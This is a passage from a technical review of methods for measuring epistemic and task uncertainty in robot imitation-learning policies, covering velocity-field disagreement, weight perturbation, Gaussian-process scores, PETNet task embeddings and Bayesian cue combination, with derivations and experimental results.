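Römer and colleagues compare the policies' velocities instead. They start from the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each policy's action distribution from the pooled one. The KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. The average divergence between pairs of policies is an upper bound on the entropy-based measure, so they only need to compare two policies at a time.

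The next step uses a property of the standard form of flow matching, in which the velocity *v* determines how the logarithm of the density changes around a partly formed chunk *A*:

$$\nabla \log p_\tau(A) = \frac{\tau\, v(A, o) - A}{1-\tau}$$

If this expression for one policy is subtracted from the same expression for another, *A* cancels and only the difference in velocities remains. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so their divergence is zero at τ = 0. Adding up its growth until the chunks are finished gives

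$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_{A^\tau \sim p_1}\left\lVert v_1(A^\tau,o) - v_2(A^\tau,o)\right\rVert^2 d\tau$$

This holds exactly for ideal velocity fields and approximately for trained networks. To compute the velocity-field disagreement (VFD) score, the detector generates a few chunks with the first policy. At each step, it also computes the velocity the second policy would give the same partly formed chunk, and adds the weighted squared difference between the two velocities to a running total. It then repeats the process with the policies swapped and averages the results. With ten steps, the weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last step, so differences count most when the chunk is nearly complete.

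Römer and colleagues tested whether VFD, computed on the first observations of a task, predicts how often the policy succeeds at it. They used ten long tasks from LIBERO and measured the rank correlation between low uncertainty and high success, where 1 is a perfect ordering. VFD reached 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a policy with 6 billion weights that also learns to predict future images. The best alternative, generative uncertainty (GU), reached 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27 respectively. GU compares the finished chunks that two policies produce from the same noise.

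They also used VFD to detect failures during a task. Across two simulated environments and a real robot arm, its balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. The advantage came from avoiding false alarms. VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND.

VFD adds computation to every action chunk. On the real arm, SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk, and VFD added 89 milliseconds, with a balanced accuracy of 73%. A reduced version, which compared one chunk at a single flow time, added only 32 milliseconds, but its accuracy was 70%. An ensemble of four policies reached 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

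### Using disagreement to request demonstrations

An engineer can also use epistemic uncertainty to decide what to demonstrate next, as in SAVE, a procedure by Römer and colleagues. SAVE needs a set of tasks and a collection of possible starting observations for each task. In every round, it computes the VFD of each start and averages the results within each task to get the task's uncertainty *U*. It then draws a task with probability proportional to *U*ᵝ and requests an expert demonstration from the most uncertain start in that task. After several requests, the engineer fine-tunes both policies on a mixture of old and new demonstrations and begins the next round.

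The exponent β controls how strongly SAVE favours uncertain tasks. At β = 2.5, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is about 5.7 times as likely to be drawn. SAVE draws at random because the scores go out of date within a round. A single new demonstration may resolve most of the uncertainty about a task, but the policies don't learn from it until the round ends. If SAVE always chose the most uncertain start, it might also use its requests on a few odd scenes.

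In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, the first version of the same paper, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues reported that SmolVLA succeeded in 67.1% of runs after 15 rounds of five demonstration requests, compared with 54.6% when they chose demonstrations at random. In the later version, most of the benefit came from choosing tasks by uncertainty, which raised success by 11.1 percentage points over choosing them evenly. Choosing starts by uncertainty added 3.4 points.

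A real robot arm had to place a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl and put a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 requested demonstrations, its average success rate was 47% with SAVE and VFD and 39% with the next-best method. Each evaluation had 30 runs, so the 8-point gap is weak evidence on its own.

### Disagreement under small weight changes

Lee and Har avoid training a second policy by making small random changes to the weights of the first. If the training data determine the right action firmly, slightly different networks should still produce it. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), replaces selected weight matrices *W* with

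$$W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\, A B^\top$$

where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random Gaussian numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to the layer and σ sets the size of the change. For π0.5, *A* and *B* have 64 columns each, so they take far less memory than a full set of changes to a matrix whose sides are at least 2,048 long. The detector runs the original policy and four altered versions from the same starting noise, and the score is the variance of their actions. The alterations stay fixed for the whole attempt, and the robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

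This set-up allows a direct comparison of the two terms in the variance formula. PFD varies the weights while holding the noise fixed, and ordinary action sampling does the reverse. Lee and Har tested both on 6,000 runs from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changes to the surroundings or to the objects' positions or appearance. PFD predicted failure with a higher AUROC than action sampling on all 12 groups of tasks, averaging 0.866 against 0.814. Entropy computed from sampled actions averaged 0.843 and beat PFD on six of the 12 groups. RND averaged 0.736.

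Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. In 50 runs, PFD reached an AUROC of 0.862, while RND reached 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features may be a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting.

PFD needs no training, but an engineer has to choose σ. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 for the version on the real arm. On the real arm, σ = 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than chance. Lee and Har chose these values by checking how well the scores separated successes from failures, so in practice PFD requires some recorded failures.

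The need for tuning also shows how PFD differs from a posterior. The Laplace approximation changes a weight more when the data constrain it less, whereas PFD uses the same σ for every matrix it alters. PFD is better understood as a measure of how sensitive the policy is to small changes in its weights, and that sensitivity may or may not reflect missing data.

Römer and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, using an altered copy of the policy in place of the second ensemble member. Balanced accuracy on the real arm fell from 73% to 68%. When they altered only the part of the network that generates actions, balanced accuracy was at most 62%. This result fits Lee and Har's decision to alter the vision-language part of π0.5, where the policy interprets the scene.

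### The variance of a Gaussian process on the policy's features

Keller and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single policy without altering it. They place a Gaussian process on the policy's features and use its posterior variance as the score. A Gaussian process is a prior under which the values of a function at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel sets the correlation between the values at two feature vectors *z* and *z*′:

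$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The width ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Before any data arrive, the function's value has variance 1 everywhere.

Suppose there is one training observation, with features *z*₁, and the value measured there includes noise of variance λ, known as the ridge. The measured value at *z*₁ and the unknown value at a new point *z* then have the covariance matrix

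$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & k(z,z_1) \\ k(z,z_1) & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For Gaussian variables, learning one value reduces the variance of the other by the square of their covariance, divided by the variance of the known value. The remaining variance is

$$u(z) = 1 - \frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Distance from the training point | Correlation *k* | Remaining variance *u* |
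|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| ℓ | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 3ℓ | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The score is therefore close to 0 at a training observation and close to 1 far from all of them. With *N* training observations, *Z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_N), the same calculation gives

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where *K* contains the correlations between all pairs of training observations. The matrix inverse accounts for overlap between them. For example, a point with one training observation at distance ℓ on either side has a variance of 0.35 instead of 0.63. If both observations were at the same place, the second would tell the model almost nothing new and the variance would stay at about 0.63.

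The formula does not include the measured values, so the score needs only the features of the training observations, not actions, outcomes or failures. This makes it easy to compute but weakens its link to the policy. The Gaussian process describes a hypothetical function on the policy's features, and its variance measures how well the demonstrations cover the region around an observation. Even where the variance is low, the policy may not have learned to act well.

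Keller and colleagues tested two versions, which they call heads. The context head uses averaged image and instruction features from the vision-language part of SmolVLA, plus the robot's state. The decoder head uses features from just before the action output, computed from a fixed noise sample. Both heads first rescale the features so that ‖*z* − *z*′‖ is a form of Mahalanobis distance. They did not compare the heads with a plain distance score, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process contributes.

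### The comparison on LIBERO-10

Keller and colleagues repeated the SAVE experiment with their own scores. The ten target tasks were the long LIBERO-10 tasks that Römer and colleagues also used. Keller's team first trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations of 30 other tasks and three of the ten targets. They ran the whole study with three random seeds and, for each seed, trained a second policy used only for the ensemble scores.

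To test whether the scores predict success, they ran the policy three times from each of 50 starts per task, both before any requests and after ten rounds of random requests. Both heads matched VFD in rank correlation with task success, but simply counting each task's demonstrations did at least as well.

One experiment tested the scores as a guide to new demonstrations by running SAVE for 15 rounds of five requests each and changing only the score. The table gives averages over three seeds. The last column is the extra computing time per round for scoring and, for the ensemble methods, for fine-tuning the second policy.

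| Method | Rank correlation with success | Success after 15 rounds | New demonstrations from 75 requests | Extra GPU minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context head | 0.77 | 65.7% | 75 | 1.0 |
| Decoder head | 0.75 | 61.8% | 75 | 12.0 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 61.9% | 69.3 | 43.8 |
| GU | 0.66 | 64.4% | 62.7 | 44.6 |
| Random choice | – | 54.7% | 46.3 | – |

All four scores beat random choice, but three seeds are too few to rank the context head, GU and VFD. VFD ended below the 67.1% that Römer and colleagues reported for it, possibly because training runs vary.

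Part of the benefit over random choice may come from avoiding repeats. In the experiment, a request could return a demonstration that the policy already had. Once the context or decoder head has trained on a demonstration's observations, the variance at the start of that demonstration falls almost to zero, so neither head ever selected the same demonstration twice. Random choice obtained only 46 new demonstrations on average. A fairer test would exclude repeats for every method.

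The savings in computing time are clearer. Over 15 rounds, the context head needed about 15 minutes on a graphics card, while VFD needed about 15 hours, including the initial training of the second policy. After training, scoring 500 starts took 0.8 minutes with the context head, 8.9 with the decoder head and 38.8 with VFD. The savings should be larger for bigger policies, because a second policy would take longer to train, while the time for the matrix calculation depends only on the number of training observations. Keller and colleagues used about 10,000 observations, and much larger collections would need approximations that they have not tested.

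### Why the entropy of one policy's actions is different

A simpler measure is the entropy of the action chunks that a policy generates from one observation, but it captures uncertainty under only one setting of the weights. The Bayesian formula subtracts this entropy to leave epistemic uncertainty. The entropy therefore cannot show whether another policy that fits the demonstrations equally well would have acted differently.

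A learned variance has the same limitation. *LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that outputs a variance along with each velocity. For a predicted velocity *v*, a target *u* and a variance *s*², its training minimises

$$\frac{(v-u)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2$$

The first term penalises a variance too small for the error, and the second penalises one too large. The best value of *s*² is the average squared error at similar training observations. The objective does not determine *s*² far from the training data, so the network has to extrapolate it, as it does the action. *LM-X* notes that the variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

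Entropy can still correlate with epistemic uncertainty. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) finds that a single policy's velocity field is simple and nearly affine when the next action is unambiguous. The field departs from this form when several actions are valid or when the policy must extrapolate to an OOD observation. A signal from the field may therefore help predict failure without showing whether more demonstrations would help.

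Keller and colleagues found that, before any requests for demonstrations, SmolVLA's sampled actions spread more widely on the seven target tasks that had none. The entropy of its action chunks therefore correlated with how little data each task had, with a rank correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds of random requests, when every task had some demonstrations, this correlation fell to 0.21, while VFD's was 0.82.

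The relation also varies between policies. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the rank correlation between low action entropy and task success was 0.31 for SmolVLA and 0.14 for X-VLA. For FastWAM it was −0.29, so the policy's actions tended to vary more on tasks where it succeeded more often.

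## Measuring how clearly a demonstration identifies the task

A robot that learns each new task from a cue must first infer which task the cue shows. If it infers the wrong one, it may carry out the wrong task even when its policy is well trained for the scene. Task uncertainty is how unsure the robot is about that inference.

In meta-imitation learning, every training task comes with several demonstrations. One is the cue, and the robot learns to reproduce the actions in another, where the same objects are in different places. Repeating the cue's movements would not work, so the robot has to learn what the two demonstrations have in common. After this meta-training, it receives a cue for a new task, such as pushing an object it has never handled.

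### Learning a new task from a cue

One approach changes the policy's weights. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, introduced a method known as MIL, which takes a gradient step on the cue:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{cue}}(\theta)$$

Here θ contains the policy's weights, α is the step size and *L* is the squared error between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in task *i*. Meta-training then tests the adapted weights on another demonstration of the same task and improves the starting weights:

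$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{new}}(\theta_i')$$

The resulting weights give a usable policy after a single gradient step on one cue. MIL cannot compute an error from a video without recorded actions, so for such cues it uses a substitute loss learned during meta-training.

Finn and colleagues tested MIL on a simulated arm that had to push one of two objects onto a red target. The cue showed which object to push. They ran six trials on each of 74 held-out tasks, for a total of 444. MIL succeeded in 85.81% of trials when the cue included the demonstrator's actions and the state of the arm, and in 66.44% when the cue was only a video.

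Another approach keeps the weights fixed and gives the controller a description of the task. *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (James, Bloesch and Davison, 2018) uses two networks, together called TecNets. One turns the first and last frames of a cue into a task embedding of 20 numbers, and the other, the controller, receives this embedding with each new camera image. An extra loss term makes the embeddings of cues for the same task more similar to each other than to those of other tasks. TecNets succeeded in 77.25% of the pushing trials with video cues. Success fell to 2.49% when the researchers replaced the embedding with zeros.

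With several cues *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, TecNets average the embeddings and rescale the result to length 1:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i f(c_i)}{\left\lVert \sum_i f(c_i) \right\rVert}$$

The individual embeddings also have length 1. Their average is nearly that long if they point in similar directions and much shorter if they conflict. The rescaling removes this evidence of disagreement before the embedding reaches the controller.

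### Confident errors about the task

In *Modeling Task Uncertainty for Safe Meta-Imitation Learning*, Matsushima, Kondo and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier work assumed clear cues. A real cue may be noisy or fit more than one task, and a robot that doesn't measure task uncertainty will act on it anyway.

Newer policies can make the same mistake. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) describes a VLA that learns a task from a single video. In cluttered scenes, the same demonstrated actions may fit several objectives (*ICLR*, 2026). In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) built a policy that looks up the relevant part of a demonstration as it acts. They tested it on a real robot that had learned three ways to fold laundry.

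Given a demonstration, the robot made the requested fold in 59 of 75 runs. It completed a different fold in eight runs, mixed two folds in four, and dropped a sleeve in four. A version that received written instructions succeeded in 74 runs and dropped a sleeve in the other. Most of the failures with demonstrations were therefore errors about which fold to make. Patel and colleagues attribute the weaker task conditioning to the small number of training tasks. The policy outputs only actions, so it gives no direct estimate of its uncertainty about the task.

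### A distribution instead of a single embedding

Matsushima and colleagues' method, PETNet, replaces the TecNets embedding with a Gaussian distribution over task embeddings. Its embedding network receives the first and last frames of the cue *c* and outputs the distribution's ten means μ(*c*) and ten variances σ²(*c*). The TecNets embedding network also has 20 outputs, and the rest of the architecture is almost the same.

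At each meta-training step, PETNet draws a cue and a separate demonstration from the same task. It then samples an embedding by adding scaled random noise to the mean:

$$z = \mu(c) + \sigma(c)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The controller π receives this *z* at every step of the demonstration, and the loss is the squared error of its actions:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \pi(o_t, z) - a_t \rVert^2$$

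Because μ(*c*) and σ(*c*) enter *z* through simple arithmetic, the error can adjust the embedding network and the controller together.

On a new task, PETNet no longer samples *z*. The controller uses the mean, *z* = μ(*c*), and a detector can use the variance to measure task uncertainty. The variance affects the robot's actions only if an alarm triggers a fallback.

### What PETNet detected

Matsushima and colleagues used the pushing benchmark from MIL, with 769 tasks for meta-training (including validation) and the 74 held-out tasks for testing. PETNet succeeded in 72.52% of trials, compared with 66.44% for MIL with video cues. The fairest comparison with TecNets is a version that, like PETNet, does not train the controller on the actions in the cues, and it reached 70.72%. PETNet succeeded in eight more of the 444 trials than this version, so the two probably perform about equally well,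 and PETNet's added variance output did not reduce success.

The researchers then looked for the demonstrations with the highest variances in the original data, and they show six of the top 13. In five, the arm pushed both objects, and in the sixth, one object completely hid the target. Nobody had labelled these demonstrations as unclear. Six selected examples do not show how often a high variance indicates a bad cue, or how many bad cues had a low variance.

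They also made four kinds of artificial cue, in which the arm stayed still, the arm moved at random, the objects were missing, or randomly placed squares hid parts of the view. The average standard deviation was clearly larger for all four than for normal cues. These are extreme cases; a motionless arm, for instance, gives the network two almost identical frames, which never happens in a successful push. The averages don't show how much the distributions overlap, so they can't be used to calculate a detection or false-alarm rate.

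To test whether the variance predicts failure, the researchers trained a one-class support vector machine on the variances from the training tasks. This classifier learns what most of the data look like and flags the rest. The researchers assumed that 1% of the training cues were anomalous. Because the classifier can flag any kind of unusual value, they checked that every cue it flagged had at least one large variance.

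Robots succeeded about 10% less often with flagged cues than with the others, which is some evidence that the variance is useful. But with overall success near 73%, the robots must still have succeeded with well over half of the flagged cues, so refusing them all would have prevented more successes than failures. Flagging a cue makes most sense if the response takes little effort, such as asking for another demonstration.

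All these tests took place in simulation, with the same robot and camera for the cue and the task. Every task involved pushing, and only the objects changed. The results therefore don't show whether the variance would rise for a cue that could mean either pushing or lifting, or for a video of a person.

Using only the first and last frames also limits the kinds of uncertainty PETNet can measure. If two tasks end in the same arrangement but require different paths, the network receives the same information for both. In drawing tasks, where the path matters, Patel and colleagues found that a full demonstration reduced error by 80.7% in simulation compared with an image of the finished drawing.

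### Why the variance is not necessarily a posterior

PETNet's output looks like a Bayesian posterior over tasks, but its loss has no term that ties the distribution to a prior. The following example shows why that matters. Suppose the embedding is a single number *z* and the controller's action equals *z*. The right action is −1 in one task and +1 in another. Some cues fit both tasks equally well, so training pairs these cues with each task half of the time. If the network gives such a cue mean *m* and variance *s*², the expected loss is

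$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-a)^2\right] = m^2 + 1 + s^2$$

For the ambiguous cue, the loss is lowest at *m* = 0 and *s*² = 0, so ideal training would produce no variance, and the robot would take an action halfway between the two right ones. A true posterior would put half of its probability on −1 and half on +1, giving a variance of 1, but sampling from it would raise the expected loss from 1 to 2. The best variance for a clear cue is also 0.

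The same argument applies to any fixed controller. For a given cue, each value of *z* has an expected loss. Sampling *z* averages these losses, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest loss in it. A sufficiently flexible embedding network can therefore do at least as well by choosing the single best value of *z* for each cue.

Researchers have observed this problem in variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a distribution over codes. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that the variance would collapse to zero without a further constraint. *The Usual Suspects?* (2019) finds that, under squared error, any positive variance can only make reconstructions worse. *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2018) describes variance collapse in a related model and counters it with a penalty that keeps the variances closer to 1.

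PETNet's variances did not vanish, and they were larger for unclear cues. Training may have ended before they could vanish. The pressure to shrink a variance weakens as the variance gets smaller, and it is weak from the start if the controller hardly responds to the corresponding part of the embedding. Training may have narrowed the distributions for common cues more than those for rare ones. In that case, the variance would partly measure how rare a cue is instead of how many tasks it fits. For a cue with no objects, the network has to extrapolate the variance, as LM-X does far from its training data.

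The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the variance. If all means and standard deviations were ten times larger and the controller's weights on *z* were ten times smaller, the robot would act identically, but every variance would be 100 times larger. An engineer therefore can't transfer a threshold from one trained PETNet to another. The variance is best treated as an empirical score that needs testing on cues people have labelled as clear or unclear.

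### Training with a prior

PEARL, a method from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, does include a prior. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls it a landmark and a frequently used benchmark. PEARL infers a distribution *q* over task embeddings from the robot's experience *c* and adds a penalty to the loss:

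$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ell(z)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

where ℓ(*z*) is the loss when the robot uses embedding *z*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single number with mean *m* and variance *s*², the KL divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

The penalty grows without limit as *s*² approaches zero, so the variance cannot collapse. It also fixes the scale, because the prior has variance 1. And it increases with the amount of information in the embedding, so the embedding should contain only what helps with the task.

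Adding this penalty to the example with actions −1 and +1 gives a best variance of

$$s^2 = \frac{\beta}{2+\beta}$$

With β = 1, the variance is 1/3 for both ambiguous and clear cues, but the mean is 0 for the ambiguous cue and −0.67 or +0.67 for a clear one. A prior therefore prevents collapse but does not guarantee that the variance will reflect ambiguity. In a real network, the variance can differ between cues, partly because the controller may be more sensitive to *z* in some regions than in others.

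Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL's exploration by having a simulated point robot search for an unknown goal on a semicircle, with a reward only near the goal. The robot sampled an embedding from a distribution, kept it for a whole attempt, and used the outcome to update the distribution. It began to adapt after five attempts on average. A version with a single embedding instead of a distribution could not solve the task. The distribution produced useful guesses about the goal, but the experiment did not test whether the distribution's width could identify an unclear demonstration.

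*Visual Goal-Directed Meta-Learning with Contextual Planning Networks* (2021) compared its planning method with an imitation baseline that used task embeddings, a behaviour-cloning loss and the PEARL penalty. This baseline is close to PETNet with a prior, and comparing the two on labelled ambiguous cues would show how much the prior contributes.

### Rewarding an honest spread

A different training term can make the distribution wider for ambiguous demonstrations. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, infer what a demonstrator was trying to achieve, in the form of a reward function. Their method, PEMIRL, represents the task by a variable *m* and trains a network *q* to infer *m* from a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. One part of the objective is

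$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m),\; \tau \sim p(\tau \mid m)}\left[\log q(m \mid \tau)\right]$$

In practice, PEMIRL infers the task variable *m* from a real demonstration, runs its policy with that value to generate a trajectory, and trains *q* to recover *m* from the trajectory alone. Yu and colleagues added this term because the reward function might not depend on *m* without it.

The term also helps measure uncertainty. Suppose *m* = −1 and *m* = +1 lead to the same trajectory equally often. The best Gaussian *q* then has mean 0 and variance 1, the same variance as the true posterior. A narrower distribution would do worse because it would give both correct answers a low probability. If the trajectory determines *m*, a narrow distribution does better. Ambiguity therefore leads to a wider distribution, unlike in the squared-error example.

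This applies only to trajectories like those the policy generates, so a cue with missing objects could still receive a narrow distribution. Yu and colleagues evaluated the learned policies and rewards but did not test whether the method detects unclear cues. In one test, they moved the barrier in a simulated maze after the demonstration. A policy retrained on the inferred reward found another route and scored −9.04, close to the expert's −5.37, while policies that imitated the demonstrator directly scored about −29.

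### Combining several cues

A person can show a task more than once. To combine cues, Matsushima and colleagues multiply their distributions. The product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The combined variance is always smaller than the smallest individual variance, and it doesn't depend on the means. If two cues have means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each, their product has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. The variance would also be 0.5 if the two means were equal. The robot would therefore appear more certain after receiving conflicting cues, and it would act on an embedding halfway between them that may not correspond to any task.

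Matsushima and colleagues found that the standard deviation fell as the number of cues increased. The arithmetic would produce a drop even if every cue showed a different task, so the drop is not evidence that the robot understands the task better.

Success rates are more informative than the combined variance, which falls by 80% with five cues of equal variance. In the experiments by James and colleagues, going from one cue to five raised success from 77.25% to 80.86% for the full TecNets method, and from 70.72% to 72.07% for the version most comparable to PETNet. Finn and colleagues raised MIL's success from 66.44% to 70.50% by averaging the gradients from five video cues.

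Multiplication is justified only under certain conditions. If the cues show the same task and are independent given that task, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) \propto \frac{\prod_i p(z \mid c_i)}{p(z)^{\,n-1}}$$

The denominator is needed because each posterior already includes the prior, so a plain product would count the prior *n* times. Suppose the prior has variance 1 and two cues are so uninformative that their posteriors equal the prior. The correct combined variance is still 1, but the plain product gives 0.5. Showing the robot the same useless video repeatedly would eventually bring the variance below any threshold. PETNet has no explicit prior to divide by.

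PEARL also multiplies Gaussian factors, one for each step of experience. It does this both in training and at test time, so the network can learn to keep the individual factors wide enough, whereas PETNet trains on single cues and multiplies only at test time.

The problem affects other models that combine predictions in this way. *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, the variance of such a product shrinks to zero as the amount of data and the number of models grow, so the product becomes overconfident. *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes* (2023) describes a method that combines examples using the formula above and a prior, and notes that each example's weight does not depend on the other examples. An example that contradicts all the rest can therefore keep its full weight.

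A detector can look for conflict by comparing the means. One simple statistic, which statisticians use to check whether several measurements agree, is

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If two cues show the same task and their variances are accurate, *Q* averages 1 per dimension of the embedding. Another option is to average the cues' distributions instead of multiplying them. The resulting mixture's variance is the average variance of the cues plus the variance of their means. The table compares these measures for two cues, each with variance 1.

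| Means of the two cues | Variance of the product | Variance of the mixture | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |

A value of 8 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of cases. PETNet's variances may not be accurate, so an engineer should first compute *Q* for many pairs of cues from the same training task to see which values are normal. The pushing data has six cues per task, which makes this easy.

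A heavy-tailed prior loses most of its influence if the data contradict it, whereas a prior without heavy tails always leads to a compromise with the data, according to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019). In *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, Gagnon (2021) calls heavy tails a natural way to resolve conflicts and wants heavy-tailed priors to give similar results to ordinary priors when the sources agree.

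For example, Cauchy distributions centred on 0 and 4, with scale 1, have a product proportional to 1/17 at each centre and 1/25 halfway between. The product has two peaks, one near each cue, while the product of Gaussians has a single peak at 2. The two peaks show that the cues disagree, but not which cue is right.

### Ambiguity that depends on the scene

PETNet computes its variance from the cue alone. If a cue clearly shows a robot pushing a red cup, the variance will be the same whether the robot now faces one red cup or two. A clear cue can also show a task unlike any in meta-training, so a narrow distribution does not rule out task novelty.

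Several recent studies examine ambiguity in the context of a scene, mostly for written instructions. *AmbiK* (2025) provides 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous and an unambiguous wording. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several mugs. Such pairs would be a harder test for PETNet than blank or motionless cues because only one detail changes. *CLUE* (2026) trains a network to recognise ambiguity from the attention maps of a vision-language model, which show how strongly the words relate to different parts of the image. If several objects fit the instruction, the attention spreads across them all.

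The robot's behaviour may not reveal that an instruction is unclear. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested VLAs with missing or wrong instructions. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of runs on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, but in only 5.8% on tasks where it did not. In another test, robots completed a task in 96.7% of 30 runs despite being instructed not to. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the models' late-layer features with over 99% accuracy. A detector using these features could flag a faulty instruction even when the robot's actions look normal.

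A robot may also identify the task correctly but be unable to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes this case from ambiguity. The system samples several action sequences from the policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the world, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After calibration on labelled examples, the system keeps every option that is plausible enough. If several options remain, it treats the instruction as ambiguous. If only "none of the above" remains, it concludes that the policy cannot do the task. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods without calibration. The approach depends on predicting the outcomes accurately.

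*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies which features are unclear in a person's demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrations vary in how close the arm comes to a laptop, the distance may be unimportant, or the person may not have thought about it. A single variance would indicate that something was unclear, but not that the laptop was the reason. The method explains the unclear features to the person. In a study with a real robot arm, people then gave more informative demonstrations than they did without guidance or after only watching the robot.

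Some properties of a task remain hidden no matter how clear the cue is. For example, a bar with an off-centre weight may look like any other bar until the robot lifts it. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCOUT, which represents such properties as a vector. After each attempt, SCOUT compares the predicted outcome with the actual one and adjusts the vector to reduce the error.

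The researchers also adapted PEARL to imitation learning for comparison. On a task of sliding a brick with unknown friction, this version needed 5.03 attempts on average, compared with 10.24 for behaviour cloning, and SCOUT needed fewer still. They argue that PEARL has no explicit error signal to correct a wrong inference. But SCOUT's vector has no variance, so it doesn't measure task uncertainty before the first attempt.

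## Recognising a task unlike those seen in meta-training

A cue can identify a task clearly even if no similar task appeared in meta-training. For example, a robot that has practised only pushing may receive a flawless demonstration of opening a drawer. Task uncertainty can then be low while task novelty, the distance from the tasks used in meta-training, is high.

Suppose a single number *z* describes each task, and across the meta-training tasks *z* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot makes four observations of a new task. Each equals *z* plus noise with variance 0.25, and their average is 4. The posterior variance *v* and mean *m* are

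$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{1} + \frac{4}{0.25} = 17, \qquad v = 0.059, \qquad m = v \cdot \frac{4 \times 4}{0.25} = 3.76$$

The posterior standard deviation is only 0.24, so the robot has identified the task precisely. But under the learned prior, the average of four observations has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.25/4 = 1.0625. A value of 4 lies 3.9 standard deviations from that mean. Only about one familiar task in 10,000 would give an average at least this extreme.

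The posterior variance does not show this, because it depends on the number of observations and their noise but not on their values. It would also be 0.059 if the observations averaged 0.5, which is typical of the training tasks.

The posterior mean is also a poor guide, because the prior pulls it towards familiar tasks, especially when the robot has seen little of the new task. After a single observation of 4, the posterior mean would be only 3.2.

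### The marginal likelihood as a novelty score

The example has two levels. Each task has its own parameter, and the parameters of all tasks come from a shared prior. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes. Meta-training uses many tasks to estimate the settings θ of the shared prior. For a new task with data *D*, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z \mid D, \theta) = \frac{p(D \mid z)\, p(z \mid \theta)}{p(D \mid \theta)}, \qquad p(D \mid \theta) = \int p(D \mid z)\, p(z \mid \theta)\, dz$$

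The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the tasks that the prior allows. It doesn't depend on *z*, so a robot that only needs to identify the task can ignore it. Its negative logarithm is a natural score for task novelty. In the example, the score for observations *y*₁ to *y*₄ with average *ȳ* is

$$s = \frac{\bar{y}^2}{2 \times 1.0625} + \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}{2 \times 0.25} + \text{constant}$$

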